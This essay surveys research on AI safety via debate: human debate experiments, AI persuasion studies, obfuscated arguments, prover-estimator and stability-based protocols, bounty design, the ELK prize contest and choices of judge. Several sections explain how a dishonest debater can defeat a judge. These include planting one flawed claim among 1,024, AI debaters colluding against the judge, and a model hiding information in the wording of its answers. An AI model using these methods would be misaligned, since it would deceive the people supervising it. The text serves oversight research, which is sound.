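They also warned that their result with humans might be too optimistic. The dishonest debaters may have missed a winning strategy or given up on it too soon, in which case some of the 84% came from their mistakes. Reading the transcripts cannot settle this, because a reader would have to invent the missed strategy, then guess whether it would have fooled the judge and whether the honest side could have answered it. The researchers thought that searching for such strategies might become practical only with AI systems that debate well.

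There is some reason to share the worry. The NYU protocol had neither recursion nor cross-examination, so dishonest debaters could have used the tricks that OpenAI's designers had found. Yet when the researchers classified the debates that judges got wrong, only 8% depended on slight differences in meaning. This may be because physics puzzles leave more room for equivocation than stories, where both sides can quote the text, and because the judges could ask for clarification. The students may also have argued as they would in a tournament, without looking for weaknesses in the protocol as a designer would have.

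### AI systems that argue better than champions

GPT-4's clumsy lying is no longer a good guide to what AI systems can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading models with several groups of people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026. The groups included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them former world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

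The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of these debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They gained 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

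The AI's lead came largely from volume. It averaged 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion correlated more strongly with the number of claims than with the number of accurate claims, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were accurate.

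This makes length limits in debate look more important than they did in 2019, when they mainly kept the judge's task short. With a limit of 250 characters per turn, or about 45 words, a current model could not flood the judge with claims, and the study suggests it would persuade about as well as a coached champion. Without a limit, an honest opponent might not have room or time to answer everything. More claims do give the opponent more to refute, but this helps the opponent only if the judge notices the refutations.

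The study was closer to consultancy than to debate, however, because a single persuader spoke to each listener and nobody was there to point out errors. The topics were policy questions with no answer key, so the models were not defending something they knew to be false. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a debate judge, who gives a verdict straight away.

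Even with these reservations, the NYU debaters can no longer stand in for the most persuasive liar a protocol will face. A team that used only human opponents in 2026 would be testing its rules against people whom current models can match in persuasiveness at the same length and exceed at greater length.

### Why the honest side needs equal skill

A better dishonest debater improves the test only if the honest debater improves too. If the dishonest debater is much stronger, judges will side with it under almost any rules, and the experimenter will reject a sound protocol. If the honest debater is much stronger, a bad protocol will pass. Even if a protocol gave the truth no advantage, an honest debater rated 400 Elo points above the dishonest one would win about 91% of the debates and meet OpenAI's 90% target.

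The 2020 call favored the honest side by matching trained, paid honest debaters against unpaid volunteers who were new to the rules. This suits looking for problems in the rules, because if a newcomer can repeatedly beat a trained opponent, they probably have a serious flaw. A long run of honest wins would have been much weaker evidence that the rules work, because training alone might explain it.

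The NYU experiment was better balanced, since people from one pool took both roles and were randomly assigned an answer to defend. Even so, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong (about 11 of 24), the honest side failed to use important evidence from the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater deliberately lied because it seemed the best way to win. For this reason, the researchers asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, rather than to punish every lie as heavily as possible, as the original proposal for debate would have required.

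More skilled debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, which Michael and colleagues took as a reason for optimism, though they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too. The comparison with GPT-4 fits their view, because judges did better with stronger debaters and worse with stronger consultants. But it covers only two levels of skill, and the improvement with stronger debaters was not statistically significant.

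In the planned use of debate, one model plays both sides, so the sides are evenly matched. Barnes told Filan that this first drew her to the idea. She thought that if people do not favour the truth even slightly when judging two equally matched debaters, there may be little hope of supervising such systems by any method. Experiments with human debaters can match the two sides in knowledge as well as skill. OpenAI's debaters told each other beforehand what they meant by their terms, so that the honest one could predict the answers to cross-examination.

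The closest match is a person who argues against herself, though she can use only lies she can invent. Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about two pipes squirting water. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther than the other. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw.

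## Obfuscated arguments, a failure found by human opponents

Barnes's puzzle about the two pipes was an example of a problem that had worried OpenAI's team since late 2019. The team's debate rules required a judge to accept an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by making a very large argument with a small mistake somewhere, because the honest debater would not know which part to attack. Barnes and colleagues described such arguments as too "big" for either debater to understand and made them the next problem to work on.

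By December 2020 the team had changed the rules to deal with evasion, ambiguity and stalling, but obfuscated arguments remained a problem. Barnes and Christiano had also seen them in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to win, such as drawing attention away from a weak point. The new rules prevented most of those other tactics, which probably made obfuscated arguments easier to notice. The team believed it could construct one for every physics question it was studying, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

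Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard for the debaters to compute. In the human debates, a dishonest debater could often cause this problem on purpose with an argument in ordinary language that looked like an honest one.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano's definition has four parts:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
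2. A small number of flawed steps, perhaps only one, makes the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so large that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be confident that the program has bugs without being able to point to one, and the author probably can't either.

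In a dispute about ambiguous words, by contrast, the honest debater knows what is wrong, and cross-examination can settle the meaning. Cross-examination achieves little against an obfuscated argument, because the copies can answer every question clearly and consistently and the honest debater still doesn't know which answer is false.

Taking more care fixes ordinary errors. A judge can reread a sentence, and a debater who overlooked a useful quotation can look again. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may already have done everything an equally able person could do in the time. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. If she knew, an equally able opponent could probably find it too.

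### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that it is 7 × 13.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports that it does, according to a test. He supports the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it classifies a number as not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X that the smaller factor is about equally likely to be above or below. She then claims that there is no factor below X and none above it.

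The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If he could reliably tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can give the same reply to his argument, saying that one of his two claims must be wrong but she can't tell which.

If the debate continues, it ends in both cases on a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one, where hardly any small range of numbers contains the factor.

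Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. An opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be some evidence that it contains none, while failing to find a factor is much weaker evidence that none exists. They thought their physics arguments lacked this difference.

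### One false claim among 1,024

To build an obfuscated argument in ordinary language, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. One of these assertions has to be false, and she defends each in the same way.

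If the honest debater disputes a subclaim that is true, the dishonest debater gets to defend a true claim. If he disputes the step from a subclaim to the answer, the rest of the debate assumes that subclaim is true, even if it isn't. After many rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or can assume many false claims, from which she can easily argue for a false answer.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater asserts A and "if A then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two is false. To defend A, she picks another even-odds statement, B, and asserts

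- if B then A;
- if (if B then A), then A.

Both of these are true if A is true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first when B is true and the second when B is false. She can keep splitting claims this way as often as she likes, and if A is false, the tree will have exactly one false claim at the bottom.

After ten levels there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down, so an honest debater who can only guess at each fork has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and finds that the dishonest debater was right about it. The dishonest debater has to write only the 20 claims along the path, though the full tree below her answer contains 2,046. The honest debater would need about 3,070 separate debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false claim at least once, so it would be quicker to read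 all 1,024 claims at the bottom.

The scoring rule for probabilities that the team introduced in 2020 does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. On average it still favours a debater who admits the 1-in-1,024 chance of error over one who claims near-certainty, but almost all of that advantage comes from about one debate in a thousand.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge might respond by rejecting every long argument in which a single mistake would be fatal, but that would also exclude many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for each of two of their questions, and each already had around 30 claims. When the debaters disputed claims at the ends of the branches, the largest gap between their probabilities was about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes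 and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Such small doubts add up quickly. If an argument needs 17 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the conclusion is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A dishonest opponent can attack a sound argument by conceding that each step is very probably correct but insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same exchange as in the obfuscated case, with the debaters' roles reversed.

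A dishonest debater's argument differs from her own reasons for what she believes, but an honest debater's can too, so this mismatch doesn't identify the dishonest one. An honest physicist, for example, may reach an answer through instinct and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, and then has to construct a different, longer argument for the debate.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to be difficult. The honest debater's evidence might be a sense, gained from working on many physics problems, that one approach is clean and another messy, and a judge without that experience can't verify this.

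The evidence for how hard these flaws are to find was informal. When the same reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, Barnes said they had not done so systematically. The claim that the method works on every physics question therefore depends on the judgement of its inventors.

### What this did to the theoretical case

The theoretical case for debate uses classes of problems, defined by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer.

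| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. |
| MA | Every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to write out, which a fast checker using random numbers can verify with a small chance of error. |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. |
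| NEXP | Every correct "yes" has a proof, but writing and checking it may take exponentially many steps. |

The 2018 result showed that debate between ideal players lets a fast judge reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP. Both results assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and can work out every branch of the argument before choosing where to attack. An argument that splits in two at each of 100 levels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ claims at the bottom. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

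OpenAI's team had not expected real debaters to have such power. It had hoped they would understand the subject well enough to find the right branch anyway, as a good chess player finds a move without examining every game. Obfuscated arguments are built so that this understanding doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, debate is reliable only for conclusions in MA, meaning those whose supporting argument the debaters could write out in full. The debaters might then simply write out their arguments and let a model trained to imitate human judges check each step.

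This still allows arguments that are too long for a person to read, but they have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument. They wrote that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they can't, in a reasonable time, present a case that a layperson can verify step by step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a person could judge. A model that had written a large program, for example, would need to document how and why every part of it works. This gives up the main advantage of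 recursive debate, where the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol that keeps the recursion but no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only states probabilities. Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind for their safety case.

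1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely the claim in question is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and the prover predicted the direction of the change, the prover gains and the estimator loses by the size of the gap. If the prover predicted the wrong direction, the estimator gains.
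5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can pick a subclaim and insist that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing, and the estimator has not had to find the flaw.

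The honest prover now faces the difficulty. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim depends on every one, a dishonest estimator can say the same thing, that one of them is false and each is 90% likely. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim. If every subclaim splits into ten more, the error can shrink to one point at the next level, and the prover soon has very little error to expose.

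Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the main answer's probability of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε. The value of ρ is 10 for ten subclaims that must all be true, but only 4 for a majority vote in which two-thirds of the evidence supports the claim.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover who finally catches the estimator earns back all earlier losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover who knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable argument with d levels can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If the prover often lies, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward below that. A prover with an unstable argument loses whether the argument is true or false.

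The proof assumes that both debaters have access to the same abilities, and Irving acknowledged in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator can't handle. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to obtain one, because the construction uses the correct answers at every step. The construction also adapts the estimator to one particular prover, so in training the estimator should be updated several times for each update of the prover. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With two subclaims this factor is 64, and with ten it is about a billion. The bound may be far from the computation actually needed, but as it stands it rules out a single round with dozens of subclaims.

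The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

Barnes praised the technical work but replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both. She also admitted that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have used poor tactics. They could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown, for the original version, that enough independent evidence always makes a stable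 argument possible, but they left open how often such evidence exists.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same measure of stability in a simpler game. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, with ρ above an agreed limit, the challenger shows this and wins. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the subclaims support the main claim. The players repeat this with the drawn subclaim until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

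The worked example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the prover says that 66 do but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be lies. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the prover instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The table shows what happens if an argument has the same structure at each of three levels.

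| Argument at each level | ρ | Debates needed, on the order of ρ³ | Claims at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 10 of 10 steps must be right | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first row, each debate has a probability of at least about 1/64 of catching a false answer, so 191 debates catch it about 95% of the time. One loss is enough to reject an answer because an honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument never loses.

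Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for every individual question, not just on average over a set of questions, and it makes honest play the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The challenger also doesn't need to judge which subclaims are false, only to understand how they fit together.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. In the ten-level tree, where both subclaims must always be true, ρ is 2 and ρ¹⁰ is 1,024. Under any such protocol, a judge who wants to be right at least 95% of the time needs at least 922 answers about claims at the bottom, even if the helper is honest and the judge can see the whole tree.

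A better protocol would have to use something that the proof leaves out. It might exploit the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or use information about how people judge that their answers don't reveal. In computer science, inspecting the checking procedure makes much stronger proofs possible, but nobody can inspect human judgement that way.

### A training run that did not reach the problem

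Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate on QuALITY stories. The prover and estimator each started as a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge at the last step. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to the stronger models' verdicts. They updated the prover with RL after every fifth batch, rewarding it for correct final answers and for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

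Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed, so a frozen copy would probably have done as well. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the story.

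Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they argue that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence is too weak to show this, since they list small models, limited computing power and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. Their abstract reports that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The experiment does show that training may not find the best strategies even when the theorem about them is correct.

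Guan and Hou's results provide no evidence about obfuscation because they kept the debates shallow to save computation, used no arguments with planted flaws and did not measure how often neither player could find a mistake. They say their results do not refute the theory. They propose working first on reliable verdicts and coherent subclaims, then moving to deep debate trees with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

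### What a test for obfuscation needs

Human debaters found that obfuscated arguments were easy to make. The complexity results had not predicted this because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Later proofs identified the arguments that can avoid the problem, called stable arguments, which more human debates would not have done. But these proofs can't show whether a particular question in physics or economics has a stable argument. The OpenAI debates didn't settle this either, since their honest debaters may have missed better arguments.

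Short debates with quick verdicts are poorly suited to detecting obfuscated arguments. Measuring a small gain over a baseline takes a large sample, so each debate has to be short and cheap, and a debate of a few paragraphs has no room for a thousand-claim argument. Irving wrote in 2025 that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. Barnes wanted the standard to be very high reliability, with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate.

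Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, suggested a set of questions for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a proof from a textbook and the judge does not, and they argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps doesn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau was not sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

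## Paying for dishonest wins

The list that Barnes and colleagues drew up in 2019 also included offering a bounty, a sum that anyone can claim by achieving a stated result, which for a debate protocol would be a dishonest win. A wage pays for time whether or not the work succeeds, so someone who expects to lose every debate can still take the job. A bounty pays nothing for a loss, so people enter only if they think their chances are good enough. Barnes's 2020 call asked for opponents who believed in a winning dishonest strategy, and a bounty requires entrants to risk working unpaid if that belief is wrong.

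Experimenters can also pay judges for picking the right side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) paid people $4.50 for about 15 minutes of judging, plus $0.50 if they chose correctly. The bonus encourages judges to read carefully, but it doesn't reward anyone for finding a lie that wins the debate.

### No debate bounty on record

In the August 2020 call, Barnes listed prizes for dishonest wins as a possible next step if the pilot found no problem in the protocol itself. By December the team had found such a problem, obfuscated arguments, so prizes would probably have paid for a flaw the team already knew about. The report Barnes and Christiano published that month does not mention prizes.

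There is no public record of a bounty for breaking a debate protocol, at OpenAI or elsewhere, though a small or private one could have escaped notice. Some experiments have used related incentives. In their first 2022 study, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers more for a dishonest win than for an honest one, but only hired writers were eligible, and they had to defend the answers they were given. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied champion debaters who also competed for prizes, but the debaters were trying to change listeners' opinions and faced no opponent.

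### What a $500 prize buys

Suppose an attempt takes two hours and the entrant's time is worth $30 an hour, the rate OpenAI offered its trained honest debaters, so each attempt costs the entrant $60. If a dishonest win earns $500, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 60/500, or 12%. Someone with a 5% chance would lose $35 on average, and someone with a 50% chance would gain $190. The organisers don't have to work out who has a promising strategy, because entrants use their own estimates to decide whether to enter. Those estimates can be wrong, and an overconfident entrant bears the loss.

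Judges also make random mistakes. If they err in 5% of debates whatever the dishonest debater does, 100 attempts will yield about five wins by chance, and the organisers will pay out about $2,500 without learning anything about their rules. If the prize is above $1,200, a 5% chance of winning it is worth more than the $60 an attempt costs, so people can profit by entering without a strategy.

AI systems that write arguments lower this threshold. An entrant who lets a model do the writing and spends only 15 minutes on the debate gives up $7.50 of time, so a $500 prize is worth trying for at a 1.5% chance of winning. That is well below the judges' error rate, so the organisers could receive a large number of entries that rely on luck.

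They can protect themselves by asking for three wins in four debates. The probability of managing that by luck is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.00048,

or about 1 in 2,000. But four debates take four times as long, so the prize has to rise as well if it is to attract the same people.

| Rule | Prize | Entrant's time | Chance needed to break even | Expected payout for luck, per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
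| One win | $500 | $60 | 12% | $2,500 |
| Three wins in four | $500 | $240 | 48% | $24 |
| Three wins in four | $2,000 | $240 | 12% | $96 |

With a $500 prize, the stricter rule would attract only people who expect to win at least 60% of their debates. A $2,000 prize would also attract people who expect to win just over a third. A dishonest strategy that wins 90% of its debates passes the test 95% of the time, and one that wins 70% passes 65% of the time. One that wins half passes only 31% of the time, even though it leaves honesty with no advantage. The organisers could let an entrant with such a strategy try again.

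This arithmetic assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If the question itself is misleading, all four judges may choose the wrong answer whatever the entrant does. To check, the organisers can have an ordinary dishonest debater argue the same question before other judges. If that debater also wins, the entrant probably won because of the question and not because of a new flaw in the protocol.

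### Paying for an explanation

The organisers could instead pay for a new strategy that the entrant can explain. The entrant would write the strategy down, and a second person would try to win using only those instructions. If the second person succeeds, neither luck nor the entrant's charm can explain the win. The designers also get a description of the flaw, which they need to change the rules. Barnes and Christiano's published recipe for building obfuscated arguments would meet this standard, because another debater can follow it.

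A bounty that demands an explanation would turn away people who lie well but cannot say how they do it, so the organisers might keep a smaller prize for wins that are repeatable but unexplained.

Paying only for new strategies also requires a public list of known ones, such as evading questions or shifting the meaning of a word. A trick on the list would earn nothing unless it beat the rule the designers had added to stop it.

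### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The nearest documented case is a contest on a different problem, held in January and February 2022. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting an AI model to answer a straightforward question honestly when it knows the answer. In the standard example, a model predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. A thief might steal the diamond and hack the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The model may know that the diamond is gone, but training on answers that people have checked could teach it to say what a person watching the video would believe.

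Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for counterexamples, which are imaginable situations in which a method would still produce a dishonest model. It had already published a list of them. Its terms were as follows:

- A method that survived every counterexample on the list, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it, earned $5,000.
- A method that ARC had not considered earned $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.
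- Sums in between went to promising methods that ARC had already considered and to proposals that came with new counterexamples.
- When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, and later entries had to deal with it.
- ARC decided who won, and it warned that the rules "aren't fully precise".

It also gave $11,000 in all to four people who had published proposals before the contest began.

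*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that by mid-January ARC had received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for the best of them. ARC would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. Most entries came in the final month, and *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals in total. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Barnes shared one of the prizes.

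ARC's response to one popular proposal shows how it decided what to pay for. The proposal was to reward a model for answers that help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. But the model could hide information in the wording of false answers, and the second AI could learn to read it. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so a proposal that failed in this way earned only an honourable mention. Some entrants prevented this, for example by limiting the model to a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. To defeat these versions, ARC had to assume that the model could hide information in its claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon, so those entrants won prizes. In a debate bounty, the equivalent test would be whether the designers have to add a rule to stop the entrant's strategy.

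Sixteen of the 28 people or teams on ARC's list of prizewinning ideas had proposed some version of the same idea. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of entries but had underestimated how much they would overlap with one another and with its own work. A debate bounty could likewise end up paying many times for one trick. The organisers could pay only the first person to find each trick, but that would discourage people from discussing half-formed ideas in public.

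Winners can also share the money. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won a prize for earlier work estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without a remark by another entrant, Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's remark adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, so the winner proposed giving him 25% of the money.

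ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and had no time to correct its mistakes. A debate bounty that pays for wins would need less discretion, because a judge's verdict and an answer key determine who won, but paying for explanations would again require judgement calls.

Besides having a different subject, ARC's contest paid people mainly to build something, which ARC then broke, whereas a debate bounty pays people to break what the organisers have built. ARC's entrants also had no opponent and no judge to fool. ARC's counterexamples only had to be conceivable, and it said that they might never come up in practice, while a dishonest win has to happen in front of a judge. The contest shows that money can attract many thoughtful proposals in a few weeks, but not how often paid people could deceive a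 judge.

### Paying people not to collude

A $500 bounty for dishonest wins can lead the debaters to collude. If the honest debater earns a fixed wage, that debater can agree to lose in exchange for half of the bounty. The organisers could remove this incentive by paying $500 to whichever debater wins, since the pair would then earn the same total either way, but 100 debates would cost $50,000 in prizes.

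A cheaper approach is to make collusion hard to arrange. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, participants could not see who else was in a debate until they had filled in a feedback form about it. The organisers of a bounty could also hide identities, choose opponents at random and use a different honest debater in each of the four debates, so that an entrant would have to find and bribe three of the four. Judges need the same precautions, because a share of the prize would be worth far more to them than a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

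When two people fix a match for money, that is a fault in the experiment. But Engels and colleagues point out that the simple form of debate assumes the debaters oppose each other, and that advanced AI systems might work together to deceive the judge. If an entrant found a way for two copies of a model to collude without outside payment, that would be a flaw in the protocol and valuable to know about.

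### When nobody claims the prize

The meaning of an unclaimed prize depends on the rule for winning it. If one win is enough and judges err at random in 5% of debates, the chance that 100 attempts produce no winner is about 0.6%, so an unclaimed prize would suggest that the judges were better than expected. If entrants need three wins in four debates, the prize would go unclaimed if the protocol were sound, but also if few people had heard of the prize. The organisers therefore have to publish how many people entered and how many debates they played.

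The prize also has to be large enough to justify inventing a strategy. The $60 in the example covers only the time it takes to play a debate. If inventing a strategy takes 100 hours, worth $3,000, and has a one-in-ten chance of success, it isn't worth starting for a prize below $30,000. An unclaimed $500 prize would therefore show only that nobody who heard of it already had a strategy they trusted. Even a large unclaimed prize can leave the question open. The $50,000 ARC offered was enough to pay for weeks of work, but ARC's results give reasons why each family of proposals fails without arguing that no solution exists.

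A person won't spend two hours on a trick that has a 1% chance of earning $500, because the expected return is $5. But an AI debater can easily try such a trick in thousands of training debates.

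## Who judges

How often a trick wins depends on the judge as well as the debater. An argument that fools one in a hundred careful readers may fool half of readers who skim. In training, the judge will probably be a model, either one trained to imitate human verdicts, as Barnes expected, or a weaker AI model that judges directly. Experimenters testing protocols have used four kinds of judges in place of that model.

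| Judges | Skill | Motivation | Cost | Likeness to the final judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the research team | High, but they often know the answers and the known tricks | High, though they may want the rules to work | Takes time from designing the rules | Low |
| Screened crowdworkers | Whatever the screening tests select for | They gain by finishing quickly unless the set-up prevents it | A few dollars a verdict | Fairly close to a model that imitates ordinary people |
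| Paid contractors | Grows with training and practice | Steady, since hourly pay doesn't reward haste | Similar per verdict, plus training | Close to a model that imitates trained judges |
| Weaker AI models | Broad knowledge, uneven at checking arguments | They don't get bored, but they repeat the same mistakes | Lowest | The same, if a model like them judges in training |

Crowdworkers and contractors cost about the same per verdict. Online participants earned $4.50 for judging one debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, and a contractor paid the $30 an hour that OpenAI offered debaters would earn $5 for a ten-minute verdict. AI judges cost much less. Getting the 75,000 AI verdicts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* from people instead would have cost about $340,000 at $4.50 each.

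### OpenAI's three attempts

Barnes and colleagues had two explanations for their first crowdworkers' poor verdicts in 2019: the workers rushed, and they could not question the debaters. Able judges who took about an hour and could ask questions also failed, which made the debate rules the more likely cause.

Barnes reports in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* that the August 2020 judges again came from Mechanical Turk. Because of the recursive rules, they had to settle only one narrow claim, in five minutes, instead of following a whole argument as the 2019 judges had.

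The 2019 rules also told judges that if a debate ended early because nobody had challenged an objection, they should assume that any objection the debaters had conceded was probably valid and that no other obvious objection existed. This let judges rely on the debaters for everything outside the last round. The assumptions fail when both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect which strategy is best, as long as an honest debater beats any lying opponent, but they had not worked out how it would affect training.

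The screening test selected people who reason well but get easy physics questions wrong. An AI judge is likely to know a lot of physics but reason less reliably, so five minutes with a screened worker may be a poor guide to how the AI will behave.

### Four styles of argument, applied to either side

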